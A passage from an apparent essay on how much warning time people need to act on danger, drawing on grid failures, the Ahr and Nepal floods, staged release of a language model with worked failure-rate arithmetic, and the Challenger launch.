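$R$ includes the time it takes to notice the alarm, believe it, decide and act. The condition does not depend on how large the danger would eventually become, so the operator can meet it without knowing the tail. But she does need to know the fastest the danger can grow, and that can be missing from her data too. If the neighbour's failure adds 50 megawatts in a second, a telephone call is too slow, though an automatic breaker might be fast enough.

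People on the Ahr had time to leave. Ludwig and colleagues report that the German and European forecasting models had predicted the large-scale weather pattern well, and the water took hours to rise. But a warning doesn't keep houses from flooding. The reinsurer Munich Re put the losses in Germany at €33 billion, so the valley needed both time to evacuate and better-placed buildings.

People also have to believe the warning. In October 2021, floods in south-western Nepal killed more than 120 people after the usual monsoon season had ended. According to Kelder and colleagues, anecdotal evidence suggests that people at first didn't believe a flood could come so late in the year. They were judging the warning against their own experience, which is also a trailing window. Kelder and colleagues suggest that warnings of unprecedented events could use special wording or compare the event with similar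 ones in the past.

Staged exposure reduces the harm done before a developer can respond, even if the response is no faster. Suppose a language model will receive a billion prompts a day, one in 100 million causes a serious failure, and the developer needs three days after the first failure to find the cause and fix it. With a full release, about 30 more failures happen in those three days. If the developer starts with 1% of the traffic, a failure occurs about once in ten days, and the chance of another during the three days is 26%.

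The rule of three can guide how fast to expand. After a stage without failures, another stage of the same size could still produce about three failures, and one ten times larger could produce about thirty. Even these figures assume that later users resemble the first ones. If the developer starts with trusted customers, the first stage probably includes no determined attackers, so its lack of failures is little evidence about the failures attackers could cause.

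Staging also requires that somebody notices the failures and that the first few are bearable. The pauses by AI developers are similar, because stopping a training run helps only if the developer sees the danger before the model does the damage.

It can also become impossible to stop after a particular moment. On the morning of the Challenger launch, NASA could have delayed the launch until the weather was warmer. But nobody can shut down a solid-fuel booster once it is burning, so after ignition even a perfect warning of the leak would have come too late.
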